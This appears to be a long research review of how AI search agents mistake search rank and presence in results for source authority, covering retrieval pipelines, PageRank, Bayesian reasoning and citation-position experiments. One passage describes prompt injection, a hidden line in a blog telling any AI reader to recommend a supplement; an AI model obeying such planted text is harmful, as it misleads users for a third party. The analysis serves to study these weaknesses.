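# How AI search agents mistake search rank and availability for source authority

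## How a document reaches a search agent and becomes part of its answer

A search agent is a language model that writes its own search queries, reads the results, and then writes an answer or takes some action. ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all work this way when they look something up. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and places them in the model's input so that the answer can draw on them. RAG lets a model cover events that happened after its training, and it gives readers citations to check. It also makes the answer depend on the documents the search system supplies, which are chosen mainly because they match a query. It is hard to say who in the process has checked whether those documents are credible.

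*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) opens with the question of whether drinking water with meals dilutes gastric juices enough to affect digestion, because the web offers conflicting answers. Mayo Clinic, the American medical centre, states that water causes no problem, while lifestyle blogs claim that it hinders digestion. An agent that searches for the answer may well find both claims.

### From the web to the index

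A search company has to find pages long before anyone asks a question. According to Google, automated programs called crawlers download pages, which they find mostly by following links from known pages. Software then analyses the text and stores it in an index, the collection of documents that the search system can return. Crawlers find the vast majority of listed pages without anyone submitting them by hand.

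Some pages never enter the search index. A site owner may forbid crawling, a page may sit behind a login, and when several pages have similar content, Google picks one to represent the group. Google also gives low quality as a reason for leaving a page out, so selection depends partly on merit. But none of these checks would exclude a tidy, readable blog post that is wrong about stomach acid.

### From the index to a short list

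The agent first decides whether to search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from different companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. One assistant might therefore answer the water question from memory while another searches the web.

When an agent searches, it rewrites the user's prompt as a shorter query, and often issues several. In the donated conversations, later queries took more of their wording from earlier results, so a blog that appears in the first round can influence what the agent looks for in the second.

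The search system now has to match the query against the index. The older method compares words. A standard formula, BM25, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. The newer method uses embeddings: a model *f* turns the query *q* and each passage *x* into lists of numbers, or vectors, and the system measures how closely the two point in the same direction:

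sim(q, x) = f(q) · f(x) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(x)‖)

Embedding search can match a passage about "stomach acid" to a query about "gastric juices". Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* (2026) describes a retrieval system, which the company says powers Copilot and ChatGPT, that runs embedding search first and leaves finer matching to later stages. Both embedding search and finer matching measure relevance, meaning how well a document matches the query. A passage that defends the dilution theory and one that refutes it will probably both score well, because they discuss the same subject in similar words.

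Hua and Xiao (2026) note in passing in *Semantics Delivery Network* that a lookup by web address can fail, but a search for the closest *k* passages always returns something. If the index held only blogs on the water question, the top results would be blogs.

Many systems run both kinds of matching and merge the results. *CMIP-Forge* (2026), an agent for climate research, takes 50 candidates from each and combines them by reciprocal rank fusion. Rank is a document's place in an ordered list, with rank 1 at the top, and the fused score of a document *d* is

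score(d) = Σ 1 / (c + rank of d in list i),

where the sum runs over the lists and *c* is a constant, commonly 60. A page third by words and tenth by embeddings scores 1/63 + 1/70, about 0.030. A page first in one list and missing from the other scores only 1/61, about 0.016. The formula takes in positions and nothing else.

A reranker, a slower and more accurate model, then reorders the retrieved documents. *InfiniSearch* (2026) keeps the 1,000 documents most similar to the query, then uses a model that reads the query and document together to order the top 100 by relevance. In deep research agents, which search many times before they write a long answer, the reranker can also filter out documents before the agent sees them. The design in *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) passes on only a selected subset of each search's results.

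Documents may already have been judged for reliability before an agent retrieves them. In a small curated collection, the agent may be able to use those judgments directly, as the CMIP-Forge agent does when it filters its literature by journal and by "quality tier". On the open web, reliability only partly determines the ranking. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* lists Bing's ranking criteria in rough order of importance, with relevance first and quality and credibility second, ahead of user engagement and freshness. Quality and credibility include which sites link to a page and how well it separates fact from opinion. Microsoft assumes that people want authoritative pages, but Bing will return less credible ones to a user who clearly wants them, and an agent that searches for "why water with meals is bad for you" might look like such a user. Because the engine combines all these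 criteria into a single order, the agent cannot tell whether a page ranks third because it fits the query or because good sites link to it.

### From the short list to the answer

A search agent receives a short list of results. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues counted about 14 results per query on ChatGPT, 9 each on Claude and Grok, and 5 on DeepSeek. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's.

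For each result, the agent typically sees a title, an address and a snippet. *EcoGEO* (2026), which builds a test environment for search agents, makes its snippets by finding the passage that best matches the agent's query and cutting it to 150 characters. This selects for relevance a second time, within the page, so the snippet will probably omit a line where a blogger admits to having no medical training. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Web search tool*, lists an address, title, date of last update and content for each result, but no field for how reliable the source is. The address does include the publisher's domain, which the agent may or may not use to judge reliability.

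The next step depends on the product. In the simplest mode that Microsoft offers developers, the model forwards the user's question to the search tool and bases its response on the "top-ranked sources", without planning. OpenAI lets reasoning models run a search, open a page, and find text within a page. The agent could first weigh Mayo Clinic against a blog when it chooses which pages to open. But it may not be able to read the pages it chooses. Hua and Xiao tried 1,430 live addresses from search results with a commercial page reader and got usable text from at most 75 per cent. When a publisher blocks automated readers, the agent is left with pages from publishers that allow them.

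Software cuts passages, usually a few hundred words or less, from the pages that load and places the best matches in the context, which is all the text the model can read when it writes its answer. A document in the context has presence, whatever its rank. The software again selects by similarity, and Hua and Xiao warn that a very similar passage may contain nothing useful and can even mislead the model. Claude models from version 4.6 on can write code that filters results before they enter the context, but Anthropic says the purpose is to keep relevant content.

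The model then writes an answer that cites only some of the pages returned to it. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13.3 per cent of the addresses it had received, Claude 19.9 per cent, Grok 1.8 per cent and DeepSeek 34.1 per cent. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of the claims in answers had support in a returned page that the answer did not cite. Some of those claims may have come from the model's memory and merely agreed with the page, but a reader who checks only the citations could easily miss a blog that shaped the answer.

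The only explicit judgement of reliability comes from outside the pipeline. OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers restrict searches to chosen domains or block others. These optional settings apply to whole websites, and someone has to choose the sites in advance.

This looseness mattered less in older search engines because a person read the results. Microsoft Bing's *Evolving role of the index*, published in May 2026, explains that a person skips bad results and tries again, whereas an AI system commits to an answer and may combine several sources into a single statement. Ordinary search therefore aims at "likelihood of relevance", according to the paper, while a system that feeds an AI must measure "strength of evidence".

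### Relevance, authority and credibility

The pipeline mostly leaves out what library science calls cognitive authority. Patrick Wilson, a philosopher turned librarian, used the term in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (1983), a book about the many things people know only on someone else's word, and about whose word deserves weight. White, in *Patrick Wilson*, quotes his definition: "influence on one's thoughts that one would consciously recognize as proper". Such authority comes in degrees and is limited to particular subjects, so Mayo Clinic has it on digestion but not on tax law.

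People usually consult a text because they don't know the subject, so they can't test its claims directly. Rieh's *Credibility and Cognitive Authority of Information* (2009) describes the indirect tests that Wilson thought they use instead: the author's standing, the publisher's standing, the type of text (people trust a dictionary without knowing who compiled it), and whether the content seems plausible. An agent could apply all four to the water question, and none of them depends on how well the page matches the query.

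Source authority is a source's standing as knowledgeable about a subject, which gives reason to believe it, while credibility is a particular reader's judgement. Rieh locates credibility in the person assessing a document rather than in the document itself, so a blog can be highly credible to its followers but have no authority on digestion. Yao and colleagues draw a similar distinction and treat authority as an objective property of the source. This goes further than Wilson, for whom an expert nobody recognises is not yet an authority, but it suits the study of agents, where researchers want to know whether a source deserved the agent's trust.

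Popularity, which is distinct from authority, is how much people link to, visit or follow a source. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for authority because they can count it. Yao and colleagues score websites by PageRank, which is based on links, and Amani and colleagues call a domain "more authoritative" when it stands higher in Tranco, a ranking of popular websites. This is often harmless, but a lifestyle site can draw far more traffic than a society of gastroenterologists while having less authority on digestive disease.

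Wilson's account of libraries fits search systems fairly well. In White's summary, a librarian delivers writings without vouching for them. Wilson called someone in this role an aid, as opposed to a consultant, who has read the literature and can say what is worth trusting. A search engine acts as an aid, but a person who asks an assistant about water and digestion gets the kind of finished answer a consultant would give. Somewhere between the search and the answer, the system treated its sources as trustworthy, whether or not any component did so deliberately.

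An agent can be said to "believe" a page when it endorses the page's claims, by presenting them as true, recommending them or acting on them. Citation alone is not enough, since an agent may cite a blog in order to correct it. Because this definition is based on behaviour, it avoids the question of whether a language model believes anything in the human sense.

### Obeying a page and believing it

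A web page can influence an agent through instructions or through claims. Suppose a blog contains a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to recommend a certain digestive supplement. If the agent complies, it has mistaken part of a document for an instruction from its user. This is a well-known security problem called prompt injection. Claims can influence the agent without any such instruction. For example, the blog might include the claim that water dilutes gastric juices, and the agent might repeat it as fact.

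Wilson distinguished cognitive authority from administrative authority, the power to compel behaviour. Rieh remarks that even the world's leading expert "has no power to command". Prompt injection gives a page the power to command the agent, which no page should have. When the agent instead accepts a page's false claim, it grants the page cognitive authority that the page has not earned.

The remedies therefore differ. An agent can safely refuse every order it finds in a retrieved page, because such pages have no authority to instruct it, but it cannot refuse every claim, because it searches in order to find claims. A filter that removed all instructions from the blog would leave the sentence about gastric juices unchanged. Some cases are borderline, such as a page that urges readers to disregard all other sources. But an agent that confuses search rank with source authority is making a mistake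 about what to believe, and it can make that mistake with a page that contains no instructions.

### Two ways to misread a search result

That confusion takes two forms. An agent may treat rank as authority, giving the top page more credence because it is at the top. It may also treat a page's presence in the results as an endorsement by the search system, whatever the page's rank. People are prone to a similar mistake. Rieh notes that Google may lend its credibility to sponsored links because most users take them for ordinary results.

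An agent can make either mistake without the other. If it retrieves only one page, it has no ranking to misread, but it may still accept the page because it came from a search. An agent that is properly suspicious of search results in general might still favour whichever comes first.

For the same reason, one experiment cannot detect both the effect of rank and the effect of presence. To test for the effect of rank, an experimenter keeps the documents fixed and changes their order. *CITECHOICE* (2026) does this by replaying a recorded search by a GPT-5.4 agent with one page moved from rank 5 to rank 1. Every page stays in the context, so an agent that ignored order would pass this test even if it repeated everything it received. Testing for the effect of presence is harder. If the experimenter adds the blog to the context and the answer changes, the agent may be responding sensibly to the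 blog's information rather than to its apparent backing. The experimenter therefore has to keep the text the same and vary how it appears to have arrived, for instance as a search result in one condition and as an unsourced note in the other.

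## What a high search rank is worth as evidence of reliability

An agent that trusts the top search result more than the fifth may be acting sensibly. If a search engine tends to rank reliable pages above unreliable ones, a page's high rank is evidence that the page is reliable. The strength of that evidence depends on how the engine ranks pages, and some of the best-known ranking methods were attempts to measure authority.

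### Links as endorsements

Early search engines ranked pages mostly by their words, which are a poor guide to authority. In *Authoritative Sources in a Hyperlinked Environment* (1999), Kleinberg gave the example of a search for "Harvard". Over a million pages used the word, and the university's own home page did not use it most often or most prominently. Kleinberg suspected that nothing inside a page could establish its authority, and looked instead at links from other pages. On this view, anyone who links to a page has "in some measure conferred authority" on it.

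PageRank puts the same idea into a formula. It comes from Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper that introduced the prototype of Google. As *A tutorial on information retrieval* states it, the score of a page A is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)],

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. A link is worth more when it comes from a page that has a high score and few other links. Each score depends on the others, so a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates until they settle.

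Suppose the web consisted of three pages on water and digestion. A nutrition society links to a clinic and to a lifestyle blog, the blog links to the clinic, and the clinic links to the society. Then

society = 0.15 + 0.85 × clinic
blog = 0.15 + 0.85 × society/2
clinic = 0.15 + 0.85 × (society/2 + blog)

The solution is about 1.19 for the clinic, 1.16 for the society and 0.64 for the blog. The society and the blog have one incoming link each, but the society scores higher because its link comes from the clinic, which has the highest score and links to no other page. Someone who clicked links at random, and occasionally jumped to a random page, would spend about 40 per cent of their time on the clinic's page, 39 per cent on the society's and 21 per cent on the blog. These shares are the scores divided by three.

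Now suppose the clinic publishes a correction of the blog's claim about stomach acid and links to the blog so that readers can see the error. The blog's score rises to 1.00, while the society's falls to 0.70. The clinic's correction has moved the blog ahead of the society because the formula counts links and ignores the words around them.

Kleinberg's method starts from a query. It takes the top 200 results of an ordinary text search, then adds the pages they link to and up to 50 of the pages that link to each, which usually yields between 1,000 and 5,000 pages. Within this set it looks for authorities and for hubs, which are pages that link to many authorities on the subject, as a good reading list does. Every page *p* has an authority weight *x* and a hub weight *y*:

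x(p) = the sum of y(q) over all pages q that link to p
y(p) = the sum of x(q) over all pages q that p links to

The program alternates between the two steps, rescaling the weights as it goes. The hubs are meant to screen out pages that are merely popular. When Kleinberg ranked pages for the query "java" by counting links alone, the top results included two good sites on the programming language, but also advertisements for Caribbean holidays and the home page of Amazon's bookshop. Real authorities on a subject tend to be linked from the same hubs, and the advertisements and the bookshop were not. Kleinberg's method is closer than PageRank to Wilson's view that authority is limited to particular subjects, since PageRank gives a page the same score for every query.

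Both methods treat a link as an endorsement, but Kleinberg listed cases where it isn't one. Many links only help readers navigate a site, and others are paid advertisements. When many pages on one domain link to the same page, collusion is a likely explanation. Even a sincere endorsement may come from someone who can't judge the matter. If lifestyle bloggers link heavily to one another, one of them could well emerge as an "authority" on drinking water with meals.

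Modern search engines, including Bing, use links as one signal among many. Google also employs human raters to assess its results. Under its guidelines, they consider a page's experience, expertise, authoritativeness and, most importantly, trustworthiness, and they apply a higher standard to subjects such as health and money. Google uses the ratings to judge whether a change to its software has improved the results, but they don't directly affect any page's rank. Other methods, such as TrustRank and Knowledge-Based Trust, try to measure reliability more directly. TrustRank spreads trust outward from sites that people have checked, while Knowledge-Based Trust scores sites by the accuracy of their facts.

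The search tools that agents use often ignore signals of authority, such as links. A company's private document collection may contain no links to count, and most matching and reranking software scores only relevance. A document may therefore rank first in an agent's results even though the ranking didn't consider its authority.

### How much a top rank should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out what a position is worth. Before it looks at the order, an agent has some estimate of the chance that a page is reliable on the question. Expressed as odds (the chance that it is reliable divided by the chance that it isn't), the estimate should change as follows:

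posterior odds = prior odds × P(top rank given reliable) / P(top rank given unreliable)

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. It compares how often reliable and unreliable pages reach the top.

If six of ten pages on the water question are reliable, a page picked at random has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, or odds of 1.5. If a reliable page is twice as likely as an unreliable one to come first, the odds for the top page double to 3, a probability of 75 per cent. If the engine ranks purely by relevance, and reliable pages fit the query no better than unreliable ones, the probability stays at 60 per cent. If someone has manipulated the results so that a reliable page is half as likely as an unreliable one to come first, the odds halve to 0.75 and the probability falls to 43 per cent, so the agent would do better to pick a page at random.

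These ratios are illustrations rather than measurements, but even the favourable one supports only modest trust in the top page. With a ratio of 2, that page is still unreliable one time in four. The top place accounts for 0.75 of the six reliable pages on average, which leaves 5.25 among the other nine. Each of those nine therefore has a 58 per cent chance of being reliable, down from 60 per cent before rank is considered. If an engine is fairly good at identifying reliable pages, an agent has some reason to prefer its first result but almost no reason to dismiss the others.

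The ratio also varies with the query. It is probably high for a simple fact, such as a country's capital, but may be close to 1 for a contested health question. Searching for the mistaken side of the argument can push it lower, even if nobody has tampered with the results.

A page may rank high for reasons other than reliability. If it repeats the query almost word for word, that match is enough to explain its position. If it ranks first despite a loose match, some other signal must have raised it. That signal might be links from good sites, which would be some evidence of reliability, or it might just be popularity.

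Rank adds even less once the agent knows the publisher's record. The question is then whether, among pages from publishers with that record, the reliable ones rank higher than the unreliable ones:

P(top rank given reliable, and the record) / P(top rank given unreliable, and the record)

Suppose an engine ranks a clinic's pages highly because many good sites link to the clinic. It will lift the clinic's occasional mistakes along with its correct pages, so a high rank barely changes the odds that a given page is correct. If the clinic is right about digestion 95 per cent of the time, the agent should give its page on digestion roughly a 95 per cent chance of being right. An agent that doubles the odds because the page ranks first will arrive at 97 per cent, having counted the clinic's reputation twice. The same mistake causes a larger error with a blog that is right only 20 per cent of the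 time, raising the figure to 33 per cent.

A high rank is still some evidence of reliability when it reflects information the agent lacks, such as how many good sites link to the page. Rank should therefore matter most when the agent doesn't know the publisher. Unfortunately, manipulating rank also brings the most benefit in these cases, because a page with no reputation has the most to gain from seeming reputable.

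### How people treat rank

People give rank a lot of weight. An analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine found that 32.5 per cent went to the first result and 17.6 per cent to the second. The last result on the first page drew 140 per cent more clicks than the first result on the second page. Relevance is unlikely to fall that sharply between adjacent results, so much of the difference must come from the layout.

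An experiment can separate the effect of position from that of relevance by reordering the search results. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eye movements of college students as they chose links from Google's results. According to *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, the experiment had three groups with ten search tasks each. One group saw the results in Google's order, another saw the first two swapped, and a third saw the whole page reversed. The students strongly favoured higher links even when the abstracts beneath them were less relevant. They looked more carefully when the order was bad, but not enough to make up for it. The later study, also based on eye tracking, found that trust in Google had weakened but not disappeared.

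These students trusted Google to rank relevant pages high, and relevance is mainly what a ranking measures. Someone can use rank to choose which link to open without also treating it as a reason to believe the page.

Researchers call the extra clicks that a high position attracts "trust bias". Clicks also depend on what else is on the page, so a click shows at most that someone preferred a link to its neighbours. An engine that learns from its users is therefore learning partly from its own earlier rankings. The philosopher Simpson (2011) argued on similar grounds in *Google, Crowds and Mobs* that ranking by past users' behaviour leads people to follow "foolish mobs" instead of a wise crowd, and that the harm is greatest in specialised subjects.

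Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on rank and opinion in 2015, in a paper reprinted in Epstein's *America's Digital Shield* (2023). They chose the 2010 Australian election because few Americans would have a view on it. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 real web pages, spread over five pages of results. One group saw pro-Gillard pages ranked first, another saw pro-Abbott pages ranked first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither.

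The researchers measured the percentage increase in the number of people who chose the favoured candidate. In three laboratory experiments in San Diego, with 102 people each, the increase was 48.4, 63.3 and 36.7 per cent. In an online experiment with 2,100 people from all 50 states, it was 37.1 per cent. These are relative increases, so they sound larger than they are. In the online experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose from 50 to 69 per cent of the people in the two biased groups, which is still a large effect for a change in the order of search results. After the search, 70 per cent of those who saw the Gillard order chose Gillard, against 33 per cent of those who saw the Abbott order.

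The increase was smaller among people who said they knew more about the candidates (19.3 per cent) than among those who said they knew little (38.7 per cent). Noticing the bias did not seem to help. The 120 people in the online experiment who noticed it shifted by 45.0 per cent, compared with 36.3 per cent for the rest, though with so few people the difference could easily be chance. Epstein and Robertson also ran a fifth experiment with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, and Communications of the ACM's *Search Engine Agendas* reports that biased rankings swayed them too. According to the same article, Epstein accepts that there is no evidence that any search company has manipulated election results in this way, and Google denies ever doing so.

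The effect has held up in further tests, mostly by the same researchers. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the online experiment with the 2015 British election and found an increase of 39.0 per cent. A banner warning that the order was biased cut this to 22.1 per cent, and labels on each result cut it to 13.8 per cent. Only alternating results for the two sides removed the effect. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested subjects other than elections and found increases of 25.0 per cent for views on artificial intelligence, 30.9 per cent for fracking and 17.8 per cent for whether people are born gay.

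It is less clear that people in these experiments trusted rank itself. They spent most of their time on the first page of results, where at least five of the six links favoured one side in the biased groups. They may have been persuaded because they read more arguments for that side, even if they ignored rank when weighing them. The effect of the warnings also fits this explanation, since they led people to lower-ranked results.

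In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to tell the two explanations apart. They gave 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten search results on a debated question, such as whether zoos should exist. Every page had five results for each side, and only their order varied, from well mixed to all of one side's results on top. About 70 per cent of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the amount of change did not differ significantly between the orders. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect of order" by about 8.6 to 1. Exploratory analyses suggested that people moved towards whichever side made up most of what they had read.

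This is the most serious challenge to the idea that rank itself persuades, but the test could have missed an effect. Draws and colleagues measured how far people's views moved and ignored the direction, so a one-point move towards the top-ranked side counted the same as a one-point move away from it. An order that reliably pulled people one way could have gone unnoticed if people who saw a mixed order moved just as far in various directions. The researchers had also planned their sample to detect a moderate effect, and could have missed a small one.

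Most searches are for simple facts, and *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper from the same line of research as Epstein's, argues that people learn to trust the top result because it so often holds the right answer. Epstein describes a test of this in which the answers to simple questions appeared at random places in the list. Biased political results then had less influence on the participants. They may have stopped believing the top result or started to read further down, but either way a learned expectation about rank seems to have played a part. People learn from easy questions to treat a high rank as strong evidence of a right answer, and they go on doing so for questions where it isn't.

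### Whether a search engine can stand in for an expert

Simpson's 2012 article *Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool* offers a philosophical defence of sorts for treating search rank as a sign of reliability. It argues that search engines matter to knowledge "because they play the role of a surrogate expert", a line quoted in the Institute of Network Cultures' 2012 commentary of the same title. An expert can tell a newcomer which sources to consult, and people now get much of that guidance from search engines.

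Simpson proposed judging engines by their timeliness, their objectivity, and whether they put authoritative sources first, and did not conclude that they play the role well. An engine that ranks purely by relevance would fail the test of authority. Simpson was most worried about objectivity, which personalisation threatens by fitting results to the individual user. For example, someone who already believes that water harms digestion might see more pages that agree. Simpson advised turning personalisation off or using an engine without it, and also saw a preliminary case for government regulation.

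De Villiers-Botha, in *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation*, notes that misinformation experts often advise people to check doubtful claims against reputable sources. Given Google's dominance, most people will do their checking there, so how well the advice works depends on the results Google returns.

People also disagree about what makes a search engine good. One standard is whether it gives users what they want, and by that standard an engine succeeds when it gives a believer in the dilution theory more pages that support it. *Answering machines*, a paper on how to evaluate search engines, argues that norms of knowledge apply whatever the user's goals are. If that is right, an engine can satisfy the user and still fail. An agent has less reason to believe the top page when the ranking is tuned to satisfy users than when it is tuned to put knowledgeable sources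 first.

The comparison between a search engine and an expert is weakest on the scope of expertise. *GOOGLE La disolución del experto* ("the dissolution of the expert") describes Google as a new kind of expert that has no special field and whose reliability comes from the support it receives rather than from personal authority. But support from other pages is worth more on some subjects than on others, and a page of results looks equally authoritative on all of them. A human expert can say that a question is outside their field or explain why one source is better than another, but a ranked list includes no such explanation.

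Simpson's view is most convincing as an account of where to look first. A good referral is a reason to read a page, and people often rely on referrals without treating them as proof. Whether it is also a reason to believe the page depends on the likelihood ratio for that engine and that kind of question, which neither a person nor an agent can work out from the search results alone.

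## Whether position in the results changes what an agent cites or believes

An agent may favour the pages at the top of the results, regardless of how much a high rank is worth as evidence. The simplest way to check is to look at the sources that AI search products cite. At first, those citations seem to have little to do with rank.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, put 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and to five AI search systems, including AI Overviews, the generated summary Google shows above its ordinary results. On average, 53 per cent of the domains AI Overviews drew on were missing from the ordinary top ten for the same query, and 27 per cent from the top 100. For individual pages, the overlap was even lower with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Search. It was close to zero for a version of GPT-4o that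 could choose whether to search, though that version cited no pages for the typical query.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, used 1,000 requests for product rankings, such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones". They compared the domains an assistant cited (A) with those in Google's top ten (G) by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of domains in both sets divided by the number in either:

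overlap = |A ∩ G| / |A ∪ G|

The median overlap was 0 per cent for GPT-4o, 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.3 for Perplexity Sonar Pro. GPT-4o therefore shared no domain with Google's top ten on more than half of the queries. The other figures understate how much of each assistant's list also appears in Google's top ten, because overlap is the number of shared domains divided by the number of different domains in the two lists combined. If Google returns ten domains and Perplexity cites six, two of them shared, the overlap is 2/14, or 14.3 per cent, although a third of Perplexity's sources are in Google's top ten. An assistant that cited five domains, all from the top ten, would score only 50 per cent.

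Neither study shows that agents ignore rank. An agent writes its own queries and may use a search engine other than Google, so a page that Google ranks 200th could have come first in the agent's results. Search results also change over time. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries about two months later, the two sets of links overlapped by 45 per cent for Google's ordinary search and 18 per cent for AI Overviews. To test whether rank affects an agent, researchers need to know the order of the results the agent received.

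### Swapping two pages in a recorded search

*CITECHOICE* reports how often a GPT-5.4 agent cited pages at each search rank while answering 129 everyday questions. Each search returned five pages, with up to 10,000 characters of text from each. The agent cited 85.1 per cent of the pages that first appeared at rank 1, 66.0 per cent at rank 2, 54.0 per cent at rank 3, 49.8 per cent at rank 4 and 42.8 per cent at rank 5.

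The gap between first and last place is 42.3 points, but position may not be the cause. Pages near the top usually fit the query better, so they are more likely to contain something worth citing. The agent also chose the queries that produced the rankings.

The replay experiment removes this difference by comparing pages that could both have been cited for the same fact. Before any search, the researchers fixed the list of facts that a good answer to each question would need. Another model, Grok 4.3, then read the text of each retrieved page, without its title, address or rank, and had to quote a passage that supported each fact. Two pages from the same search that supported the same fact could form a pair. The experiment used 113 pairs, one per question, and a human reviewer who could not see the ranks or outcomes later confirmed 103 of them.

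For each pair, a program rebuilt the recorded conversation, swapped the two pages, and checked that nothing else had changed. GPT-5.4 then wrote the final answer again with live search switched off. The agent never saw scores or rank numbers, so the order of the pages was its only clue to their rank. To test the effect of layout as well, the researchers ran each order twice, once with one page rewritten as plain prose and once with headings and lists, which produced four answers per pair and 452 in all.

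Placing a page above its rival raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 14.9. Some questions concerned the same fact, so the researchers grouped the 113 pairs into 89 independent families. To calculate the interval, they drew 20,000 random samples of families, with repeats allowed, and took the middle 95 per cent of the resulting estimates.

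After correction for multiple comparisons, the rank effect could easily be chance. Its interval excludes zero and its unadjusted p-value of .035 is below the usual .05 threshold, but it was one of 16 secondary comparisons. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, 16 tests would still produce at least one "significant" result 56 per cent of the time. Holm's correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 16, the next smallest by 15, and so on. The rank effect had the seventh smallest p-value, which was multiplied by 10 and rose to .35.

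A second set of 56 pairs, held back for confirmation, gave an effect of 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.4 to 5.4. This is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the original gap. The tests also used different kinds of text, since the held-out pages kept their original wording and the others had been condensed and rewritten.

Swapping results that were further apart seemed to have a larger effect on citation. Swapping neighbours changed the citation rate by −3.3 points, swaps of two and three places changed it by 13.4 and 13.0, and swapping first and last place changed it by 30.0. But only ten pairs were in first and last place, and the interval for them ran from 0 to 60. Each distance was also tested on different pairs, so the pattern may reflect the pages rather than the distance. Nine of the held-out pairs were also swapped between first and last place, and their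 average effect was zero.

In one of the ten pairs, a traveller asked whether to use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry, two ways of entering the United States, and the search returned a page on each from the same government site. The Global Entry page received no citations at rank 5 and one at rank 1. The Mobile Passport Control page received between five and seven citations whichever page came first.

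Order may affect how an answer divides its citations more than which pages it includes. When the rewritten page had headings and lists, it received 48.4 per cent of the pair's citations in the higher position and 37.9 per cent in the lower. This difference remained significant after the correction, with a p-value of .0018. However, it covers only the 72 families in which the answers cited at least one of the two pages under both orders, and selecting cases by their outcome can distort a comparison. Citations also vary between runs. When GPT-5.4 answered again from identical input, whether it cited a page changed 15 per cent of the time.

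### When only one page gets the credit

*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that appears to reach the opposite result. It included 252,000 trials on six models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, the model received two product reviews as its search results and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers changed one feature at a time, such as whether a review gave a price, and recorded which page the model cited first. They used fictional brand names so that the models could not favour products they knew.

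Position was among the four strongest of the 18 features tested and had a large effect in all six models. The paper reports this effect as an odds ratio, which for position is the odds that a model cites the first-listed page before the second. The ratio was 1,795 for GPT-5 Mini and above 10,000 for four of the models. Taken literally, a ratio of 1,795 means that GPT-5 Mini would cite the second page first in about one of every 1,800 answers. Vishwakarma and colleagues advise against reading such extreme values as exact and treat them as decisive wins.

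The two experiments tested different questions. In the two-page test, 86.4 per cent of answers cited a single address, so citing one page usually meant not citing the other. The GPT-5.4 agent in the replay experiment wrote answers with a median of 29 citations to six documents, so it could cite both pages in a pair. *CITECHOICE* also recorded which of the two pages was cited first. Order appeared to affect this when the rewritten page was in prose (p = .0059), but the effect was not significant after correction (p = .076).

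The pages in the two-page test were also far more alike. In the test of position, they matched in facts, prices and length, so the model had little to choose between them except their order. The huge odds ratio shows that position settles the choice when nothing else does, but not how much it matters when the pages really differ in quality. When one page was off topic, the models overwhelmingly cited the relevant page first, averaged over both orders.

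All three authors work for Sprinklr, a marketing software company, and the paper turns its findings into a checklist for brands that want AI systems to cite them. Sprinklr therefore has a commercial interest in showing that brands can influence these citations. The position effect was large in every model, so bias is unlikely to explain it, but the paper's advice to brands deserves more caution. Real agents usually receive more than two results, and those results are rarely near copies.

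### Why order matters less in realistic results

Researchers knew about position effects in language models before search agents became common. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that models tend to use information at the beginning or end of their input and overlook the middle. Studies of this effect typically moved one useful passage around among irrelevant ones, as Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues point out in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), but search results seldom fit that pattern.

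Cuconasu and colleagues first reproduced the effect under similar conditions. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, one passage that contained the answer and four that were unlikely to mislead it. The model answered correctly 80.8 per cent of the time with the useful passage first, 79.0 per cent with it second and 82.7 per cent with it last. Accuracy was highest in the last position, perhaps because the question came after the passages. A preference for certain positions in the context therefore differs from trust in a high rank.

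Misleading passages were also more harmful when they came first or last. In a further test, none of the passages contained the answer, so the model should have declined to reply. It answered anyway in 36 to 44 per cent of cases when a strongly misleading passage came first or last, and in 28 to 34 per cent when that passage was in the middle.

The researchers then presented the top five passages from real retrieval systems in the search engine's order, in reverse, in random order, and in two orders designed around the model's preferences. With the strongest retrieval system, Qwen scored 68.5 per cent in the search engine's order and 71.0 per cent in a random one. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B stayed between 74.3 and 75.5 per cent in every order. No arrangement differed significantly from random shuffling.

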